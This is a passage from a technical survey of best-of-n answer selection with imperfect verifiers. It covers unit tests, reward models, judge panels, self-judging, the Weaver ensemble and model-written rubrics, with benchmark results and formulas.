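A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Best-of-32 with the unaltered checker reached 77.2%, the oracle figure. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, 28.7% with 30% flipped, and 21.1% with 50% flipped, which is within noise of a random draw. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the required format reached 21.3%. Majority vote reached 45.5%, higher than the checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped.

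A checker that is right nine times in ten recovers only 57% of the possible gain because questions differ in difficulty. If every question had p = 0.209, the ceiling formula would give 70% for t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, well above the 53% that Hou measured. But a verifier with fixed error rates is least reliable on hard questions. When p = 0.02, wrong answers are so common that an answer this checker accepts is right only 16% of the time.

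Verifier errors also hurt selection more than training, because selection depends on the verdicts for the few top-scoring candidates, while training averages over many verdicts. When Hou used the checker with 10% errors as a training reward instead, the trained model showed no measurable loss.

### Unit tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first observed the ceiling in code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* responded to the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. It used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test sets as the ground truth. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly converted every number to an integer. It passed the standard tests because they contained only integers.

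For several weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong too often. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed, then calculated the best number of attempts, ignoring the computation used. It was often fewer than ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four models in the comparison.

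More attempts can hurt here even though each attempt at a task is as likely to be correct as the last. The model usually produces a passing program for an easy task almost at once, so the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks are easy for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves them 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the ceiling formula, a passing program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. After two failures, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt already does more harm than good on average.

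Iyengar repeated part of this work on the same released programs and added another benchmark. The two papers use "false-positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for stronger models. f is 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy across 17 models is nearly perfect.

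A strong model's wrong programs can be harder to catch than a weak model's, even when a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. The weak model is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs (f = 0.015). The strong model is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs (f = 0.31). Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

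Iyengar's refinement concerns verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or fail. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter model. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. The reward models had mostly been giving all of the larger model's answers higher scores. This matters to anyone who reuses one generator's threshold for another, but it matters less for best-of-n with a single generator, where only the candidates' ranking counts.

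### Errors at the top of the scale

When the program returns the highest-scoring answer, the verifier's average precision no longer caps accuracy. As n grows, accuracy depends increasingly on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right, and those can be right less often than the rest.

Suppose a rubric sorts answers into three levels, and the generator is right with probability 0.6. Most right answers score at the middle level, perhaps because they leave out some minor item. A few wrong answers satisfy every rubric item.

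| Level | Right answers at this level | Wrong answers at this level | Share of all answers | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2% | 10% | 5.2% | 23% |
| Middle | 78% | 20% | 54.8% | 85% |
| Low | 20% | 70% | 40.0% | 30% |

This is a fairly good verifier by the two-candidate standard. Counting ties as half, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. To find its accuracy with n candidates, work out how likely each level is to be the highest in the set, multiply by the share of answers at that level that are right, and add up. For n = 4 there is a top-level candidate in 19.2% of sets. In another 78.2% the best candidate is in the middle, and in 2.6% all four are low. So accuracy is

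$$0.192 \times 0.231 + 0.782 \times 0.854 + 0.026 \times 0.30 \approx 0.72$$

The same sum for other values of n gives the following.

| Candidates | Sets with a top-level candidate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 35% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 57% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 97% | 0.25 |

Accuracy peaks at three candidates, drops below the random draw at ten, and approaches 23% as more are added, even though the verifier stays the same. With a few candidates, the program mostly chooses between low-level and middle-level answers, which this rubric does well. As the number of candidates grows, the program nearly always finds a top-level answer, and three-quarters of those are wrong.

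A coarser rubric would do better in this case. If the program treated top and middle as one level and broke ties at random, accuracy would be 0.79 with four candidates and 0.80 with 64. Separating the two levels lowers accuracy because it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

Whether real scorers have this fault must be tested, and the answer can change with the task. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, the answer Weaver scored highest was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

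### What the ROC curve adds

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, turned such examples into a general result for requests with right and wrong answers. Any score becomes an accept/reject verifier once someone sets a threshold. The *ROC curve* plots t against f as the threshold falls from the strictest setting to the most lenient. For a given request, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p, n and this curve:

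$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - n(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{\,n-1}\,df$$

Here ψ(f) is the share of the generator's answers that score below the threshold whose false-accept rate is f. On average, n(1 − p) candidates are wrong, and a wrong candidate wins if the other n − 1 all score below it. The integral averages the chance of this over the possible scores of a wrong answer. Multiplying it by n(1 − p) gives the chance that a wrong answer wins, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that a right answer wins.

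With n = 2 the formula reduces to the one at the start of this section, and q turns out to be the area under the ROC curve. As n grows, the rest of the curve matters less and less, until only its slope m at the origin is left. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}$$

This limit exceeds p only if m is greater than 1, meaning that the strictest threshold accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In the three-level example, the strictest threshold accepts 2% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so m = 0.2 and the limit is 0.12/0.52, or 23%.

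Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope only decreases from left to right. In the example, the slope rises from 0.2 at the top level to 3.9 at the middle level, so the curve is not concave. If accuracy on a single request falls as n grows, that is therefore a sign that higher scores sometimes mean worse answers.

If the curve is concave, drawing answers one at a time and returning the first to pass a suitable threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Any advantage disappears in the limit, and the one-at-a-time method is awkward to run in parallel.

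Good results at small n are therefore a poor guide to large n. The area under the whole curve determines the result for two candidates, while the limit as n grows depends on a corner of the curve that few answers reach. Dorner and colleagues show that, for any score whose accuracy levels off below 100% and any number of candidates, there are two other scores with almost the same accuracy up to that number. As more candidates are added, the accuracy of one goes to 0% and that of the other goes to 100%. Requiring a concave curve rules out the fall to 0% but not the rise to 100%.

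A milder version of this appeared in experiments. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator on school-maths questions, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small n and differed only with more samples. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to three candidates and then diverged. A trial with four candidates may justify using four, but it doesn't justify using sixteen.

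Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples each, to estimate how p, t and f vary from task to task. It then predicts which combination of generators, samples and verifier calls will do best within a budget. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best combination in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. On software bugs, its forecasts of the top scorer's accuracy had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for extending the curve from the pilot. Those forecasts depend heavily on the highest scores, and a pilot contains few of them.

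### Why more judges may not help

Taking a majority vote of several judges can make up for the unreliability of each one. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others. Hou's random flips are independent, but the errors of language-model judges are mostly correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

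Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent judges who would carry the same information is

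$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same error correlation, φ, could never raise that figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

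*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges comparing answers are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove their shared errors. A rubric panel that selects among candidates would face the same problem, although neither result is about best-of-n.

Shared errors can make a larger panel of judges less precise. Suppose each candidate has its own probability of being accepted in a single judge call. A majority vote over many calls pushes that probability towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below. This removes random errors, but it also means that the panel almost always accepts a wrong answer that most judges accept. The panel's precision falls if the vote raises the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate.

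Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. Each call accepts 90% of right answers, always the same ones, so voting doesn't change t. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of acceptance per call and the rest have a 5% chance, which makes f = 0.47 for one call. With a large panel, the first group always passes and the second never does, so f rises to 0.60 and the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. But if every right answer had a 60% chance of acceptance per call, the vote would raise t from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% despite the higher f.

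Both patterns appear in Iyengar's measurements, which used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges to compare one call to a random judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally smaller increase. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. However, final accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the main drawback was having to make eight extra calls.

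On GPQA, the extra calls led the judges to accept wrong answers a quarter less often and right answers 7% more often, which raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates put the gain with 64 candidates at 10.0 points, about twice the actual gain, because it didn't account for how those rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

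When a model marks its own answers several times with the same rubric, its verdicts are even less independent than those of a panel of different models. If it gives a candidate the same verdict every time, taking the majority changes nothing. If its marking varies at random, repeated marking can average out the variation, but it can't correct a criterion that rewards the wrong thing, because every repeat applies that criterion.

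## Experiments where answers can be checked

Questions with a known answer let researchers measure how often a real verifier beats a random draw. In the cleanest design, researchers generate the candidates once and give every verifier the same set, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the verifiers choose.

### One set of candidates, six verifiers

*Selecting or Solving?* applies this design to multiple-choice questions about videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, usually receives 64 frames of a video and answers each question eight times, reasoning step by step. A verifier then receives the question, all eight candidates and its own sample of frames, and picks an answer in a single listwise call. The main benchmark, Video-Holmes, has 1,837 questions with six options each.

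On Video-Holmes, a random draw from the eight candidates is right 55.6% of the time, a majority vote 58.9%, and the oracle 78.8%. Doubling the number of candidates raises the oracle to 82.5% but barely changes the majority vote, which reaches 59.0%. The best verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reaches 62.0%, which recovers 28% of the gap between the random draw and the oracle, compared with 14% for the majority vote.

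A verifier that sees the question can also answer it. When a strong model picks the right candidate, it may have weighed the candidates against one another, or it may have solved the problem and looked for the matching letter. To separate the two, the experiment also gives each verifier the same questions with the candidates withheld. The *Selection Increment* (SI) is the difference:

$$\text{SI} = \text{accuracy when selecting} - \text{accuracy when answering alone}$$

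The table gives the results for five verifiers from outside the generator's family. For the two InternVL3 models, selection accuracy is the sum of solo accuracy and SI.

| Verifier | Alone | Selecting | SI | Against random draw | Against vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −3.8 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | +1.7 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
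| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +6.3 | +2.8 |

The SI falls as the verifiers get better at solving, while their advantage over a random draw mostly rises. Splitting the SI in two explains why:

$$\text{SI} = (\text{selecting} - \text{random draw}) + (\text{random draw} - \text{alone})$$

Only the first bracket measures how well the verifier chooses. The second measures how much better the generator is at answering than the verifier, which is 23.1 points for Phi-3.5-Vision. If Phi had picked candidates at random, its SI would have been +23.1, higher than its actual +19.3. A verifier can therefore choose badly and still have a large SI. When a model judges its own answers under the same conditions in which it wrote them, the second bracket is zero, and the SI equals the gain over a random draw.

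### A verifier that does worse than a random draw

Phi-3.5-Vision is the clearest case so far of a verifier that lowers accuracy. Seeing the eight candidate answers raises its accuracy from 32.5% to 51.8%, but picking one of them at random would be more accurate.

The comparison is sound because the random draw, the vote and Phi's picks all cover the same 1,837 questions. The random-draw figure leaves out the 1.06% of generated answers that contain no readable letter, but counting those as wrong would lower it by only about 0.6 points. The 3.8-point shortfall is roughly three standard errors for a sample of this size. (The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse omit 3 and 12 questions for which they returned no usable pick. Counting these as wrong costs them 0.1 and about 0.5 points of their lead over the vote.)

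Phi normally received 24 frames, fewer than the generator. With 64 frames its accuracy fell to 49.3%, so a lack of evidence doesn't seem to explain its poor performance. It also scored below the vote on two other benchmarks, by 8.0 points on MLVU-Test and by 6.8 to 11.2 points on EgoSchema, depending on the number of frames. Phi did poorly partly because it prefers options near the top of the list, but the experiments don't fully explain its results.

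The generator was a better judge of its own answers than Phi was, even though its solo score, measured with the candidates withheld, was lower at only 27.7%. That run stopped the model after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which often cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer. It was right 55.6% of the time as the generator, so 27.7% greatly understates its ability, and the SI of +28.7 calculated from that score is far too high.

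The token limit also hurt the self-judge's selections, though much less. Under it, the self-judge picked a right answer 56.4% of the time, barely better than a random draw. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a corrected program for extracting its picks, it reached 58.95%, which was 3.3 points better than a random draw but about the same as the vote's 58.90%. The vote only counts answers, so it doesn't need another model call.

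On a second benchmark, TempCompass, the self-judge picked the most common answer 95.1% of the time, which suggests how it came to match the vote. A listwise judge is given all eight answers together, so it can identify the most common one. A judge that scores one candidate at a time in the rubric loop lacks that information, so its results could be worse.

Since the self-judge's solo score is unreliable, InternVL3-8B is a better contrast with Phi. Alone, it scores only 7 points higher than Phi and 16 points lower than the generator, yet it selects slightly better than a random draw. Weak solving makes bad selection more likely, but a verifier can be a much weaker solver than the generator and still help.

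### When a strong verifier should just answer

The two strongest verifiers had mixed results on three other benchmarks. The vote figures below are for the questions Muse answered, and they differ by at most 0.3 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's questions.

| Benchmark | Vote | Muse alone | Muse selecting | Sol alone | Sol selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
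| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% |
| VRBench | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 89.3% |

In four of the six cases, the verifier's accuracy when selecting falls between its accuracy when answering alone and that of the majority vote, as expected if it sometimes chose its own answer and sometimes the majority's. On TempCompass, Muse beats the vote by 8 points but would have done better still without seeing the candidates. On VRBench, where the vote is right 91% of the time, both verifiers lower accuracy by rejecting the majority answer too often. On MLVU-Test, neither verifier differs significantly from the vote.

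The usual scoring also overstates how well verifiers select when they solve the question themselves. If a verifier names a correct option that none of the eight candidates chose, the pick counts as a successful selection. Counting such picks as wrong lowers Muse's accuracy on TempCompass from 87.2% to 83.3%. It also reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote on Video-Holmes from 3.1 points to 1.8, which is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Sol's lead over a random draw is still about 5 points. The stricter count is the relevant one for the rubric loop, because the loop can only return an answer that the generator wrote.

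These results don't support the idea that a verifier helps more when the gap between the vote and the oracle is larger. That gap, which is the most a verifier could gain, is about 11 points on TempCompass and 14 on MLVU-Test. Yet both verifiers gained 8 to 9 points over the vote on TempCompass and showed no reliable gain on MLVU-Test.

### Judging oneself, a relative or a stranger

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied self-judging across many more models. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The main comparison uses 21 post-trained models, which had been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Each model answered the questions and marked its own and the others' answers. The researchers told the marking model that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer,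 and asked it to reason before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". They didn't tell it which model wrote the answer.

The results are in terms of *verifier gain*:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

With an accept/reject verifier, accuracy on a single question can rise no higher than the verifier's precision, so the gain is the improvement that unlimited attempts would bring. This gain can be estimated from one round of answers and verdicts. Lu and colleagues checked the estimate by resampling up to ten times per question with 144 pairs of solver and verifier. Estimated and actual gains were correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

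But this precision pools the answers to all questions, so a verifier can inflate it just by telling easy questions from hard ones, as with a pooled ranking. In the earlier example, half the requests have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.3. A verifier that accepts 90% of answers to the easy requests and 10% of answers to the hard ones, whether or not they are right, has a verifier gain of 24 points but selects no better than a random draw. The correlation in the resampling test shows that verifier gain helps rank pairs of models, but the size of the gain may overstate the improvement from selection.

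On this measure, models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers by other models in their family, and most from judging answers from other families. Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall than weaker ones, but gained no more from judging their own answers. They accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families.

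One explanation is that a model tends to approve reasoning like its own. Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing embeddings, or numerical vectors, of two models' solutions to the same problem. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the two models' solutions were more similar. In 24 same-family pairs, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigns to the solver's text, gave the same result for pairs from different families.

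The quality of the solver complicates this. A strong model judging itself must find errors in a strong model's answers, whereas its cross-family average includes answers from much weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may contain errors that are easier to spot. Iyengar found a similar pattern in code. Wrong programs from stronger generators passed the tests more often, even though the tests weren't biased towards any generator. The greater leniency of strong self-judges may therefore come partly from errors that are harder to spot and partly from a preference for familiar reasoning. The effect of similarity across families supports the second explanation, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

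Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which improved average solving accuracy by 8.2% and 35.4% respectively. The post-trained models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves, but they gained more from judging other model families. The gain from self-judging shrank partly because a model that is right more often has less room to improve, but this doesn't explain why it accepts a larger share of its wrong answers.

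Reasoning models may also have already checked their answers while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that still showed some gain from judging themselves. A keyword search across four families can't prove the connection, but a second check would plausibly find little if the model had already corrected the errors it could recognise. If so, current reasoning models would gain less from marking their own answers than older chat models do.

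Verifier gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition maths than for questions about general knowledge, science and social science. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check by looking for repeated digits, even if filling it in was hard. Checking whether a particular enzyme breaks down a particular drug requires knowledge of that fact, and a model with that knowledge would probably have answered correctly in the first place. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication, since the obvious way to check the product is to multiply the matrices again. A rubric may contain both easy and hard checks. A model can count the words in an answer, but judging a criterion such as "the dosage is correct" requires the same knowledge as giving the correct dosage.

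### Confidence as a verifier

The self-judge that needs the least compute makes no extra model call. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so the program can return the candidate with the highest probability. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* tests this on GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The test uses Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had already been trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the figures cover only mixed prompts, where the oracle is always right.

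| Method of selection | GSM8K (472 prompts) | Countdown (3,483 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| The model's own confidence | 63.1% | 75.7% |
| Shortest reasoning | 69.9% | 86.9% |
| Majority vote | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained verifier of the same size | 76.5% | 96.9% |

On GSM8K, selecting answers by the model's confidence did no better than a random draw. It scored 0.7 points lower, but that difference is well within the sampling error for 472 prompts, so it is not evidence that confidence does worse than chance. On Countdown, confidence recovered 45% of the gap between a random draw and the oracle, about as much as the vote did.

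The success of choosing the shortest answer suggests a reason for the difference. Wrong Countdown attempts tend to be long, because the model tries one combination after another without finding a solution. The model may also assign those attempts a lower probability, in which case its confidence would reflect a visible sign of failure. A wrong answer to a word problem can be as short and fluent as a right one. Whatever the cause, the same model with the same scoring method was uninformative on one task and quite informative on the other, so a self-judge's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

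The trained verifier in the last row started as a copy of the generator. Given a candidate's final answer, it estimates the probability of the candidate's reasoning. During training it learned to assign higher probability to reasoning that had led to right answers than to reasoning that had led to wrong ones. Its results show that a 0.6-billion-parameter model is large enough to recognise most correct Countdown solutions. The untrained model lacked information about which of its past answers had been right.

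Even the trained verifier was no better than the vote on GSM8K, within the margin of error. It helped most on the 141 prompts where right answers were in the minority, where it was right 38.3% of the time, against 21.7% for a random draw and 19.3% for the vote. When right answers were in the majority, it was right 92.7% of the time, against 99.7% for the vote. Restricting the comparison to mixed prompts also makes gains look larger than a user would notice. These prompts are 36% of the GSM8K test, so the verifier's 12.7-point gain over a random draw amounts to 4.5 points across all questions.

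### Building one good verifier from many weak ones

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that weak verifiers can be useful. Its system, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, none of which is reliable by itself. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and several methods chose among them. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

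| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Approvals by aspect | 81.3% | 47.8% | 84.1% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, unweighted | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
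| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The first answer is as good on average as a random draw, so Weaver recovers 82% of the available gain. In the self-verification row, a model rewrites its answers as formal proofs, searches them for mistakes step by step, and compares them with one another. With 100 candidates, this method performed no better than taking the first answer.

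"Approvals by aspect" is the method closest to a rubric. Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that wrote the answers, approves or rejects each one on several aspects, and the program returns the answer with the most approvals. This gained 3.1 points over the first answer (13% recovery), slightly less than the vote gained, while the more elaborate self-check didn't help on these questions.

Weaver's advantage comes from weighting its verifiers by how accurate they are, and it estimates their accuracy almost without an answer key. It first turns every verifier's score into a pass or a fail. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and let t_i and f_i be the true-accept and false-accept rates of verifier i. If verifiers make their errors independently, two of them accept the same answer with probability

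$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ accept}) = p\,t_i t_j + (1-p)\,f_i f_j$$

Subtracting the product of their separate acceptance rates leaves the amount by which they agree beyond chance:

$$c_{ij} = p(1-p)(t_i - f_i)(t_j - f_j)$$

If a verifier can't tell right from wrong, its t equals its f and this excess is zero. Two good verifiers agree more than chance would produce, because both respond to whether the answer is right. With three verifiers, the excess agreements determine how well each one discriminates:

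$$(t_1 - f_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{p(1-p)\,c_{23}}$$

For example, suppose p = 0.5 and the three excess agreements are c₁₂ = 0.06, c₁₃ = 0.03 and c₂₃ = 0.02. Then (t₁ − f₁)² = 0.36, so the first verifier accepts right answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The same calculation gives 40 points for the second and 20 for the third. Weaver uses the same information but fits all the pairs at once by numerical optimisation.

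With those estimates, Weaver scores each candidate by Bayes' rule. Every verifier that accepts the candidate multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, and every verifier that rejects it multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Weaver returns the candidate with the highest probability of being right. A good verifier outweighs several poor ones, which doesn't happen in the unweighted average.

When a model is the only judge of its own answers, its acceptance rate doesn't show whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the candidates are right and the model accepts 72% of all candidates. It could be accepting 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, 72% of both, or 60% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. In the last case, selection would be worse than a random draw.

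Running the self-judge many times wouldn't solve this, because the method assumes independent errors. If the judge gives each candidate the same verdict every time, and the number it accepts happens to equal the number that are right, its runs agree perfectly and the formula gives an estimated error rate of zero. Different verifiers that share a bias would also inflate the estimates, but less severely. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

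Weaver also needs most of its verifiers to be better than chance. The formula yields only the square of t − f, which is the same whether a group favours correct answers or favours wrong ones equally strongly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues excluded reward models that did no better than chance on training questions. They used a small labelled sample, typically 5 to 10 questions with all their candidates, to estimate p and set the pass marks. Weaver also drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything. In one comparison, this filtering raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, and the best filtering rule differed between benchmarks.

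GPQA accuracy depended most on that setup, at 52.0% without filtering and 72.7% with the best rule. In Iyengar's test, Weaver's top-scoring GPQA answer was right about 43% of the time. The effect of filtering makes this disagreement less surprising but doesn't explain it. Weaver also did less well with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no verifier had more than about 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, well above the vote's 57.2% but far below the oracle's 97.4%. It also struggled on olympiad maths, where right answers are rare among the candidates.

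The full Weaver system produces up to 3,300 scores for 100 answers, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. Like the trained verifier for Countdown, this result suggests that a small model can select answers well when it is trained on a better source than its own judgments.

### What changes without an answer key

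Most of these verifiers failed to beat majority vote, but majority vote is rarely available for open-ended requests. A verifier that adds nothing to majority vote on video questions could therefore be worth using on prose, if it performed equally well there. The Qwen self-judge beat a random draw by 3.3 points on the video questions, but possibly because it could see which letter was most common. That gain may disappear when the answers are all worded differently.

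A strong verifier can solve an exam question and look for the candidate that matches its answer. There is no single correct wedding speech, so the advantage that strong solvers have on Video-Holmes might be smaller for speeches. But some requirements of a speech, such as its length or the names it must mention, are easier to check than any of the exam questions. We can't tell from benchmark accuracy which effect is larger.

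Quality also comes in degrees. If all four candidates are acceptable and one is a little better, a perfect verifier gains only slightly over a random draw. On an exam question where some candidates are right and others wrong, a perfect verifier always picks a right answer, while a random draw may pick a wrong one. The gains in the tables above therefore have no direct equivalent on a ten-point quality scale.

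The answer key also lets researchers catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Phi-3.5-Vision chose an option every time, and a user could not have told from its picks that they were worse than random. For open-ended requests, people or another model usually give the final grade. If that grader shares the verifier's bias toward long, confident answers, researchers will count the verifier's mistakes as improvements.

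## Experiments on rubrics that models write

A model that writes its rubric from the request alone gains no new information. Writing the criteria first might still improve its judgment, because it has to work out what the request requires before it reads a long, confident answer.

A rubric can fail because the model chooses the wrong criteria, for example by leaving rinsing out of the kettle rubric. It can also fail because the model applies the right criteria badly, for example by giving the rinsing point to an answer that only says to empty the kettle. Criteria can also be too loose. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of a rubric that omits an essential criterion and a rubric so vague that a wrong answer passes.

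Most of the experiments below give a judge pairs of answers to the same request and measure how often it picks the one that people, or another model, preferred. This rate is q in the two-candidate formula, and picking at random would give 50%. The judge usually didn't write the answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a model would rank its own candidates.

### Typical rubrics, good ones and poor ones

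In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, to compare two answers and reason before giving a verdict. They tested the trained models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each pair is the more polished one. The original version of each model, without this training, wrote the rubrics, which had a short analysis followed by yes/no questions. It saw both answers while writing, so it had more information than a model that writes its rubric before reading any candidate.

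The first experiment drew one rubric per pair and measured how much it changed the probability that the verifier gave to the better answer:

$$\Delta = P(\text{better answer} \mid \text{rubric}) - P(\text{better answer} \mid \text{no rubric})$$

For both models, most values were close to zero. Among the rubrics that made a difference, Tulu3's pushed the verifier towards the worse answer much more often than towards the better one, while Qwen3's were more evenly balanced.

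An average near zero could mean that the verifier ignores the rubrics, or that it follows them but they contain little useful information. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara drew five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 score each from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the request and separated the two answers. They then selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (scored 4 or 5) and at least one poor one (scored 1 or 2).

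| Rubric given to the verifier | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| One at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| A good one | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| A poor one | 39.6% | 49.3% |

So the verifiers follow their rubrics. A poor rubric lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy at choosing between two answers to about chance, and it lowers Tulu3's, which was already at chance, to clearly below it. Some of the poor rubrics were incoherent. One request was for a program to find the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures, and the rubric included checks both for having a list for the results and for avoiding one.

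Qwen3-8B could not reach the 74.7% by itself. GPT-5 read both answers when it scored the rubrics, so a rubric's score depends partly on whether it points to the answer GPT-5 would have picked. Some rubrics also give away the solution. For a question about the smallest possible sum of two numbers, Qwen3-8B wrote a criterion on whether the answer was 72 or an incorrect value such as 120. A model that can write that criterion has already solved the problem, so the rubric adds little information.

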